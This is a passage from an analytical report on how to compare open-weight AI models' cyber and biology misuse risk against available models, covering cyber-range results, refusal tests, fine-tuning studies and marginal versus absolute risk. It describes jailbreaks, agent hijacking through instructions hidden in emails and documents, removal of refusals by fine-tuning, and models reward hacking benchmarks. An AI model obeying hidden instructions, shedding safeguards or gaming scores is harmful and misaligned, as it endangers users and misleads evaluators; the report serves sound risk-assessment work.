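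One commercial test suggests that planning can matter a great deal. The consulting firm Booz Allen had nine American and nine Chinese models try to break into a live corporate network unaided, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. When Booz Allen gave the 15th-placed model an attack harness, a scaffold built for intrusions, that model matched Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The harness may have contributed expertise as well as organisation, so the weaker model didn't necessarily have every skill it needed already. Still, the result means that a ranking of models without harnesses can be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with them.

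A model can also get further with a larger token budget. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It finds that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps, and that the gains had not levelled off at the largest budgets tested. An attacker might therefore get further with V4 Pro than AISI did, particularly since it is so cheap to run, although each further step would cost more than the last.

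Attackers can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested V4 Pro and Z.ai's older GLM 5.1 on ten simulated break-ins, with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. V4 Pro was weaker but approached the problems differently, and Lebovic found that adding it to GLM 5.1 increased what open-weight models could do.

The chain arithmetic suggests that such an effect could be large. Suppose two models each attempt a 32-step attack. Each succeeds 99% of the time on 31 steps and 10% of the time on the other, and the hard step is different for each model. Either model alone finishes about 7% of its attacks, while an attacker who uses the better model for each step finishes about 72%. Few real pairs will complement each other this well, and the attacker has to notice when to switch. Still, a developer can't show that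 a release is harmless just by showing that it is weaker than an available model. The assessor also needs to test the two models together.

Lebovic's result also affects which model GLM-5.2 should be compared with. If GLM 5.1 was already better at hacking than V4 Pro, an attacker in June 2026 could have used it instead, and GLM-5.2 would have added less risk than a comparison with V4 Pro suggests.

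### Kimi K3's one success in ten

UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at both building exploits and attacking a network.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
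| Complete runs of The Last Ones | none reported | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the top level of ExploitBench, yet it completed the whole network attack in The Last Ones once. The Last Ones contains deliberate weaknesses, so a model can complete the attack without building anything as difficult as a full browser exploit. An assessor who looked only at that ExploitBench result would have underestimated how useful the model would be for attacking a poorly maintained network.

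One success in ten runs shows that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate goes from about 0.3% to 45%. An attacker who tried ten similar companies would have about a 3% chance of breaking into at least one if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, and more than a 99% chance if it were at the top.

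Ten runs are also too few to establish some differences that look large. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if two models have the same success rate. For one success in ten against six in ten, that probability is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For one against seven, it is 0.020. For Kimi K3's one success against GLM-5.2's none, it is 1, so completions provide no statistical evidence that either open model is better. If their true success rates were 10% and 30%, an assessor would need about 60 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

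Average progress uses more of the data, because a run that fails at step 25 counts for more than one that fails at step 3. The equal-step formula converts an average of 17 to a success rate of about 96% per step, 11 to about 92%, and 28.5 to a little over 99%. It predicts that Kimi K3 finishes about 25% of its runs and GLM-5.2 about 8%. Kimi K3's actual rate is lower, at 10%, which could be due to chance or to some of the later steps being harder than the earlier ones.

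Kimi K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 is also uncertain. If the formula were right, individual runs would vary so much that the 90% interval for that lead would run from about −2 to 14 steps, though the 11.5-step gap between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models would still be clear. The interval for the lead would be narrower if most of GLM-5.2's runs ended near the same hard step, as its stall at step 11 suggests. Publishing the end point of every run would show whether they did, without further testing. Kimi K3 also scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and together the two tests are reasonable evidence that releasing Kimi K3 gave attackers a better tool than GLM-5.2.

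Kimi K3's cyber results were also weak for a model with such strong general scores. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could be the reason. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data made from Claude's answers would include plenty of programming but very little exploitation. The accusation is unproven, but the mechanism is plausible and would allow a model to match its rivals on general benchmarks without matching their cyber skills.

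### The next generation of open-weight models

Within weeks of Kimi K3's release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had passed the level at which Kimi K3 scored zero. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for its own Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead would run from about −2 to 5 percentage points. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that the release is dangerous, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

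GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models on long attacks, despite a near-tie at building exploits. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve, though the sets of scenarios were not identical.

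In August, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's scenarios, finishing one. GLM-5.3's three completions are weak evidence that it is more reliable, especially since Irregular counts a scenario as complete after a single success. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a narrow test of finding and repairing bugs in open-source software, Kimi K3 scored 75.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 72.1%, a difference well within chance for 116 tasks. CyberBench therefore adds no support to the weak evidence from the long scenarios that GLM-5.3 is the better attacker.

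Memory can inflate narrow results of this kind. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembering the original code helps a model spot what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws in a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem could affect either side of a comparison. Writing new code for the test solves the problem, but cutting off internet access does not.

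The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a NIST estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading American systems. A lag in months is hard to convert into a difference in ability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as an apparent break from the earlier trend in cyber ability, and a four-month lag that includes such a jump represents a much larger difference in ability than it would have under the earlier trend.

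### The Vals AI test of November 2026

A test by the evaluation company Vals AI seems to contradict AISI's picture of DeepSeek. WIRED reported the test in November 2026, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes it in detail. Vals built two simulated corporate networks. In one, the model had to get into a company's network from its public website. In the other, which was meant to be harder, it had to break into one company to reach another. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives on average, compared with 81% for "GPT-6 Sol Daybreak".

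OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak as a programme that gives approved defenders access to stronger cyber capabilities. The model is GPT-6 Sol. Neither Mediafax nor a second account in The Geek names the DeepSeek version. Vals AI's CyberBench table of 5 November includes three candidates: V4 Flash 0731, V4 Pro 0813 and V4.1 Flash. The names of the first two suggest updates from 31 July and 13 August, after AISI's study. V4.1 Flash scores 73.7% on CyberBench, but CyberBench involves no network attack, so the resemblance to the 73% does not identify the model.

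The gap was wider than the averages suggest in the scenario with two companies, where GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek 21 (68%). If 81% and 73% are simple averages of the two scenarios, GPT-6 Sol scored about 75% in the other one and DeepSeek about 78%. That would fit Mediafax's remark that DeepSeek was slightly ahead in places. It would also mean that GPT-6 Sol scored higher in the supposedly harder scenario than in the other one, so the two sets of objectives may not be comparable.

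Several differences could explain why DeepSeek looks so much stronger here than in AISI's tests. Vals probably used a newer model. Vals also reported the share of objectives achieved, so a model could score well without ever finishing an attack. For example, a model that got 73% of the way through a strict 32-step chain would only reach step 23. Vals may have given the models more guidance, too. The Geek describes them as following multi-stage instructions, whereas AISI's ranges test how well a model can plan for itself.

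Another company's test is consistent with the idea that structure helps DeepSeek's models. The Israeli security firm A Security ran its system of four cooperating agents with seven models in turn, giving each model the same 100 leads to investigate in specially built web applications. The software divides up the work, so a model needs less ability to plan. V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each application contained 14 flaws, so the difference was one flaw per run.

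The Vals result is too limited to overturn AISI's. It covers two environments, and neither account gives the number of runs per model. Even if the 31 objectives were independent, the difference between 27 and 21 would have a p-value of about 0.13. The objectives are probably linked, which weakens the evidence further. As in AISI's result, though, the open model comes close on the simpler test and falls behind on the more complicated one.

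For a developer about to publish weights, the main lesson from this result is that comparing a new model with the July figures could exaggerate how much danger it adds. By November, attackers could download a DeepSeek model that may have been much better at network attacks than the V4 Pro that AISI tested. The developer would have to run the current DeepSeek model on the same range as its own model.

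### Networks that defend themselves

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access. In December 2026, AISI reported on a tougher range called Zero Energy, which has hardened settings, automated protection on each machine, and no planted route for the attacker.

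Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on AISI's July chart for The Last Ones, nearly completing the attack on average. A model can therefore nearly complete an easy range and still fail a hard one every time. Two open-weight models that both finished The Last Ones every time could still differ on a hard range by as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do.

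GPT-6 Astra's results also show that a narrow benchmark can badly misrepresent a model. It scored only 41% on CyberBench, 31 points below GLM-5.3, probably because Vals AI counts refusals as failures. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for its own tests.

Zero Energy is still easier than many real targets. It had no security staff watching for intruders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models better access than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

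Assessors should choose a range that fits the attacker and victim in the threat description. The two extortionists can look for a company with neglected systems, so a difference between two models on The Last Ones matters to them even if both would fail on Zero Energy. They can also try another company after a failure, which makes a low completion rate more useful to them than to an attacker with a single target. A state agency that wants a specific company's research may face a network more like Zero Energy, with people watching it. Two open-weight models that differ on The Last Ones may be equally useless to that agency on their own, and an assessor would have to test how much each one helps a skilled operator. AISI did not measure how much any model helps a skilled operator on Zero Energy.

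## Comparing safeguards and what survives fine-tuning

An attacker benefits from a model's skill only if the model cooperates. Two models that do equally well on a cyber range or a virology test could therefore differ in hazard because one refuses more requests. With open weights, that difference may not last, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. An assessor needs to know how both models behave as released, because many people will use them in that form, and what each could do after an attacker with a stated budget has modified it.

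### What the shipped models refuse

Whether GLM-5.2 helps with hacking depends on how openly the user states a criminal purpose. CAISI wrote 30 requests with plainly malicious or unauthorised aims, on subjects such as planning an attack and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so someone who gets past the refusals this way may get a worse answer than the model could have given.

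However, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 messages. Each task was to build a working attack on a browser engine. The requests had no openly malicious framing and could have come from a security researcher. Ten tasks are a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. But the two extortionists can probably avoid most of GLM-5.2's refusals by leaving their criminal purpose out of their requests.

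Kimi K3 was no stricter about this kind of work. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. An intruder could therefore choose between the two models without considering refusals, and could use Kimi K3's greater skill at network attacks without modifying it. The joint assessment gives no results for openly malicious questions, so the two models may still differ on those.

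GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on. GLM-5.2 had no filters, and neither would a copy that an attacker ran privately. The comparison therefore describes what an attacker would encounter today. It doesn't show that an American model would refuse more than GLM-5.2 if its developer published the weights, because the filters wouldn't be included.

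SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a worse result for GLM-5.2 than CAISI did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, which has both harmful and legitimate purposes. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a design that would test this. The study put questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and framed each question in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a request from a researcher. If a model refuses only the first version, its safeguards are reacting to the stated intent, and an attacker can avoid triggering them by not stating it.

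Each prompt in that study got a single attempt, with no jailbreak or follow-up, so its figures are lower bounds on what the models would provide. Repeated attempts can also change how two models compare, as in capability tests. If one model refuses a request 99% of the time and another 90%, 15 independent attempts have a 14% chance of getting help at least once from the first model and a 79% chance from the second. Real refusals are not independent, but the AI safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, iAfrica reports.

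Broad surveys seem to differ on how open-weight models compare with closed ones. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found the two groups generally on a par in capability and safety, except that open-weight models scored notably lower on biological risks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found huge variation in biology refusals, with the strongest safeguards in a handful of very capable closed models. Both findings can be true because a few strict closed models need not move the average much. The variation matters more than the average for a parity claim, since knowing that a model is open-weight is a poor guide to how strict it is.

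SecureBio also saw models' scores change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that providers keep changing the filters around them. A refusal result for a hosted model can therefore go out of date quickly, while a downloaded copy will keep behaving as it did in the test until somebody modifies it.

### Hijacking somebody else's agent

Refusal tests cover misuse, where the user is the attacker. In agent hijacking, which NIST also calls indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the user's AI agent reads, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The agent then follows those instructions.

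CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. CAISI also used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models did. But it never refused to build an exploit, so resistance to hijacking is poor evidence of resistance to misuse.

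Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did best on the prompt injection benchmark, where attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. They compromised two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% and 94.3% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. If the attacks were independent, a single attack would succeed about 0.2% of the time against Gemini, 7% against Kimi and 17% against Nemotron. The two open-weight models therefore also differ considerably from each other.

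Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but there is little sign that this biased the results in Nvidia's favor, since Nvidia's model had the worst prompt-injection result.

The tracker also measures reward hacking, exploiting loopholes to score well without really doing the task. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were two closed models, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Reward hacking matters to a parity test mainly because a model that cheats may also have inflated capability scores, which is a separate concern from misuse or hijacking.

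The argument from availability works differently for hijacking. An extortionist who wants help with an intrusion can pick the most useful model available, but one who wants to hijack a company's agent has to attack whatever model the company uses. If a company switches from Alder to an equally vulnerable Birch, its risk stays the same. If Birch is cheap or convenient enough that companies without agents start using them, total risk rises even though an equally vulnerable model was already available. An assessor should therefore record hijacking separately from misuse and judge it by who is likely to adopt the new model.

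### When a refusal looks like inability

A capable model can score zero on a test of openly dangerous questions by refusing to answer, so its score may not reflect what it knows. One of OpenAI's biology tests, built with the company Gryphon Scientific, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues report that its score rose above the expert baseline after OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology.

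The score of a shipped model combines two quantities:

score = share of questions answered × average score on those answered

Equal scores on such a test can hide a large difference in capability if one model refuses more questions. Suppose Alder answers every question and averages 10%, while Birch refuses four questions in five and averages 50% on the rest. If refusals count as zero, both score 10% overall. If an attacker then removes the refusals, Alder still scores 10%, but Birch scores about 50%, provided the questions it used to refuse are no harder than the ones it answered.

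Publishing refusals and wrong answers separately would prevent readers from mistaking a refusal for a lack of capability. SaferAI found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that it could not finish the cyber benchmark. Leaving such a result blank is more informative than entering a low score, because a low score suggests that the model tried and failed.

Refusals distort scores less on tests made up of harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. gpt-oss refused a substantial share of the questions on only one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the long-answer test. On the other three, which included troubleshooting ordinary laboratory protocols, its scores before retraining fairly measured what it could already do.

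### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had often estimated misuse by reporting how frequently the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the most dangerous version it could, using a nearly finished version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

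OpenAI assumed an attacker who is technically expert and well equipped to train models. This attacker can collect specialised data and spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could build one would gain little from the release. The budget is far beyond the two extortionists' means, though a state laboratory could afford it.

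OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training teaches the model to comply with unsafe requests. It reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly 0% while preserving its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. Domain-specific training tries to make the model better at a dangerous subject, in this case biology or hacking. A company that trains a model for legitimate biology or security work could raise the same abilities.

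OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 that rarely refuses, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open-weight rivals |
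|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge | gpt-oss one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | gpt-oss lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | gpt-oss lower | no clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | gpt-oss lower | gpt-oss significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | about level | about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
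| Professional hacking puzzles | gpt-oss lower | no comparison |
| Five small cyber ranges | both zero without hints | no comparison |

SecureBio's tests cover only one of the rivals because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after it had finished its analysis.

OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a High model would meaningfully help novices create a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so Wallace and colleagues treated it as below High too. This is a finding about absolute risk, since nobody outside OpenAI can download o3. They used the results in the last column to assess marginal risk, and concluded that the net new harm from the release was limited.

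Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. The model had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. None of the additional methods OpenAI tried gained more than four percentage points. On the cyber ranges, every model failed completely without hints.

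Repeated attempts would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. That many attempts would be realistic mainly for an attacker working offline.

Most of the failures came from weak general skills: the model managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI thinks cyber training made so little difference because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in those skills. The finding may not carry over to newer models, which are much better at long tasks. Axios reported that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 later built full browser exploits, which GLM-5.2 could not do. Z.ai had far more control over the model's training than an outside attacker would, and other changes may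 have contributed to the improvement. Still, it would be unsafe to assume from OpenAI's results with gpt-oss that hacking skill is hard to add.

The cyber results also can't establish parity between gpt-oss and other open-weight models, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. The closest substitute is CAISI's later comparison of unmodified models, in which gpt-oss beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both cyber tests.

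### Fine-tuning only one of the models

The main flaw in the biology comparison is that OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and left its rivals as they were. It says it lacked the capacity to retrain every model. To see which way this biases the result, let *G* and *R* be the scores of gpt-oss and a rival before fine-tuning, and let *g* and *r* be what each would gain from it. Then

measured lead of gpt-oss = (G + g) − R

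fair lead of gpt-oss = (G + g) − (R + r)

The measured lead is too large by *r*, the gain the rival would have made with the same treatment. In an invented example, gpt-oss starts at 40 and gains 8 points, while the rival starts at 42 and would gain 6. The measured lead is 6 points, but both models would score 48 after equal treatment.

OpenAI's comparison therefore tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss added. That makes a finding that gpt-oss had little or no lead more convincing, since fine-tuning the rivals would probably have reduced the lead further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst case. They think most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so where a rival scored higher, it was probably more capable.

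OpenAI reduced the bias in two ways. It tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product that reportedly builds on DeepSeek R1, to see how much web access might help an open-weight model. On the long-answer test, it used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers from rival models that refused. CAISI's experience with GLM-5.2 suggests that jailbroken answers can be less detailed, so these scores may still understate the rival models' capabilities.

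The lead on TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss as a result of fine-tuning only gpt-oss, because the original model also beat its rivals there. Those rivals might still have caught up if OpenAI had fine-tuned them too.

The bias would reverse if a later developer compared its own unmodified model with the fine-tuned gpt-oss as the available alternative. Suppose the new model scores 45 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 48. The release looks harmless, but if fine-tuning would add 8 points to the new model, an attacker could raise it to 53. Fine-tuning only the available model therefore tends to understate the risk the release adds, while fine-tuning only the new model tends to overstate it. When neither is fine-tuned, the comparison is off by the difference between the gains fine-tuning would give them, and the direction of that error is unknown. CAISI's capability results for GLM-5.2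 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have this problem because CAISI left the refusal training in every model it tested.

A developer with a limited budget could start by fine-tuning its own model and comparing it with unmodified rivals. If the highest lead consistent with the data is small enough to accept, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, it can fine-tune the closest rivals on the tests where its own model scored higher. In OpenAI's case, that would have meant fine-tuning rivals for TroubleshootingBench first.

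This shortcut works only if the developer elicits as much capability from its own model as an attacker would. If *g* is too small, so is the measured lead, and this error could cancel the cautious one. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they could have fallen short, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. OpenAI also had to finish before the release, while attackers can keep retraining a published model for years as new methods become available.

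### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the study while it was under way. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which read test transcripts and an early draft whose results came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI later reported adopting nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR counts one more as partly addressed.

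Several recommendations improved the evidence. METR found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model on it. ProtocolQA mattered most because it was the only one of the four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. Training that prepared gpt-oss poorly for ProtocolQA could have made the model look safely below High. METR therefore asked OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material closer to the test, and OpenAI did.

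METR also asked how much of each model's failure came from refusal and how much from inability. In response, OpenAI showed results for a version of gpt-oss with anti-refusal training alone. Those results distinguish knowledge gpt-oss already had from ability OpenAI added.

OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore have to take OpenAI's word that it set the thresholds before seeing the results, as should be done with an equivalence margin.

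The terms of METR's review limit how much reassurance it can offer. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. This limit probably made it difficult to propose retraining three large rival models, which might have been the most useful addition. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing gpt-oss.

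METR also points to a danger that OpenAI's scenario left out. A biology start-up could spend heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the improved weights. Attackers without the budget OpenAI assumed could download them and get, at almost no cost, any dangerous skills the retraining had added.

### When a difference in refusals matters

The first person to remove a model's refusals also does most of the work for everyone else. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, as Wallace and colleagues note, so even an attacker who has never trained a model can use one. A model's resistance to jailbreaks doesn't show whether its refusals will survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

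If both models' refusals are easy to remove, the difference between their refusal rates is of little use in predicting how much help determined attackers will get. It may still be useful for predicting how much help casual attackers will get, since they ask once or twice and give up. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 950 are casual and 50 will find or make an uncensored copy. If Alder refuses 90% of requests and Birch refuses 40%, Alder as shipped helps 95 of the casual users and Birch helps 570, while the 50 determined users get help from an uncensored copy of either model.

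A large gap in refusals can make little difference to the worst harms and a big difference to common ones. For a biological weapon, suppose one in 10,000 casual users and one in 100 determined users would succeed with help. The expected number of successes is then 0.51 with Alder and 0.56 with Birch, a rise of 9%. For something easier, such as a simple online fraud, suppose one in 100 users would succeed with help, whether casual or determined. The expected number is then 1.45 with Alder and 6.2 with Birch.

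A casual user who gets a refusal from one model may try another, so a strict new model protects few people if an equally capable and more permissive one is already available. SecureBio argues that closed models' strong biology safeguards likewise offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are free to download. A new model that is more permissive than any equally capable one adds danger from casual users even if its abilities are not new. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, so its refusal rate alone was not a reason to expect extra harm. However, its answers could still have been more useful if it had greater biology knowledge than those models.

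SecureBio's results show that a model can refuse dangerous requests more often without refusing harmless ones more often. This weakens an argument developers might make for permissive models, that refusals also obstruct legitimate scientists.

Durability matters most when removing a safeguard would cost more than the specified attacker can spend. Extending the earlier example, in which Alder and Birch both scored 10%, illustrates this.

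| Condition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 10% | 10% |
| After removal of refusals | 10% | 50% |
| After further training in the subject | 40% | 55% |

The models are equal for a casual user, 40 points apart for someone who can find an uncensored copy, and 15 points apart for a state laboratory that can afford the extra training. A study that assumes only the richest attacker would report the 15-point difference and miss the 40-point one. METR asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about attackers with few resources. OpenAI's published answer describes an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and its study does not give separate costs for removing refusals and adding skills, which would help an assessor decide which row of the table applies to the extortionists.

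Model size also affects these costs. Kimi K3 has about 23 times as many parameters as the gpt-oss model that OpenAI fine-tuned, so retraining it would take much more computing. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of fine-tuning as a factor that test scores leave out and that could make one model more dangerous than another. But a high cost no longer protects once somebody has retrained the model and shared the result, so an assessor should look for existing altered copies before assuming that an attacker would have to make one.

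Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data can be a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology data. But OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini suggests that merely reducing such data may achieve little. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyber-related data. The useful test would measure how much training it takes to restore the missing skill, and whether the result is any better than what an attacker could get from GLM-5.3 without retraining.

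Z.ai instead tried to gain time by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, Axios reported. During the delay, it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners early access. Such controls do little once the weights are public. Early access could have a more lasting effect if the partners used it to find and fix flaws, because an attacker cannot undo those fixes by retraining the model.

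## Using the comparison in a release decision

The tests show how much more a new model would help a stated attacker than an already available model would. The release decision also depends on whether the developer is concerned with marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds, or absolute risk, which is the harm the model could do regardless of what else is available. If the two models are equally capable, releasing the new one can be acceptable on marginal risk but unacceptable on absolute risk.

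### The case for marginal risk

Suppose that extortionists using the best downloadable model will carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and that publishing Birch would raise this to 102. Withholding Birch would then prevent two attacks a year. A developer who attributed all 102 to Birch would be counting 100 that will happen anyway, and might deprive hospitals and software maintainers of a useful model to prevent the other two. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a ban on publishing an equivalent model restricts careful developers without taking away the tools attackers already have.

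Withholding Birch can also make things slightly worse if companies that would have used it choose a rival that is easier to hijack.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that a developer has no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are public. But this is also a reason to care about absolute risk, because a developer who underestimates an open-weight model's risk can't correct the mistake after release.

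### The case for absolute risk

Marginal risk can be zero for every developer and still leave the public much worse off. Suppose the developers of Alder and Birch both plan to publish next month, the models are equally dangerous, and nothing comparable is available yet. If one model adds harm *H* and a second adds nothing further, then

harm with both − harm with Alder alone = 0

harm with both − harm with Birch alone = 0

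harm with both − harm with neither = *H*

Two developers planning releases can each argue that their own adds no harm because of the other's, even though the two releases together add *H*. Both are mistakenly counting a planned release as an available model. If the comparison includes only published models, the first developer to publish is responsible for all of *H*.

Parity also doesn't show whether the existing danger is tolerable. If Alder can already guide a novice through making a biological weapon, an equally capable Birch adds little risk, but the public still faces a serious one. Governments need an estimate of the absolute risk to decide how much to spend on defences such as disease surveillance. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level, and they call for more investment in society's resilience.

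Comparing a model with a fixed danger level also has a practical advantage over estimating its marginal risk, because an assessor has to measure only that model. Marginal risk is the difference between two uncertain quantities, and an error in either one changes the answer. Setting the fixed level is difficult, though, because test scores are hard to convert into estimates of harm.

### How small steps add up

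Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually bring dangerous capabilities to High or Critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. An invented example shows how. The best downloadable model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous capability, experts consider 60 dangerous, and developers may publish anything that beats the best available model by no more than 3 points. After *n* releases, the best score can be

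40 + 3*n*

The scores go 43, 46, 49, 52, 55, 58, 61, so the seventh release passes the threshold. Seven companies could have published those models, and each could truthfully say it added only 3 points.

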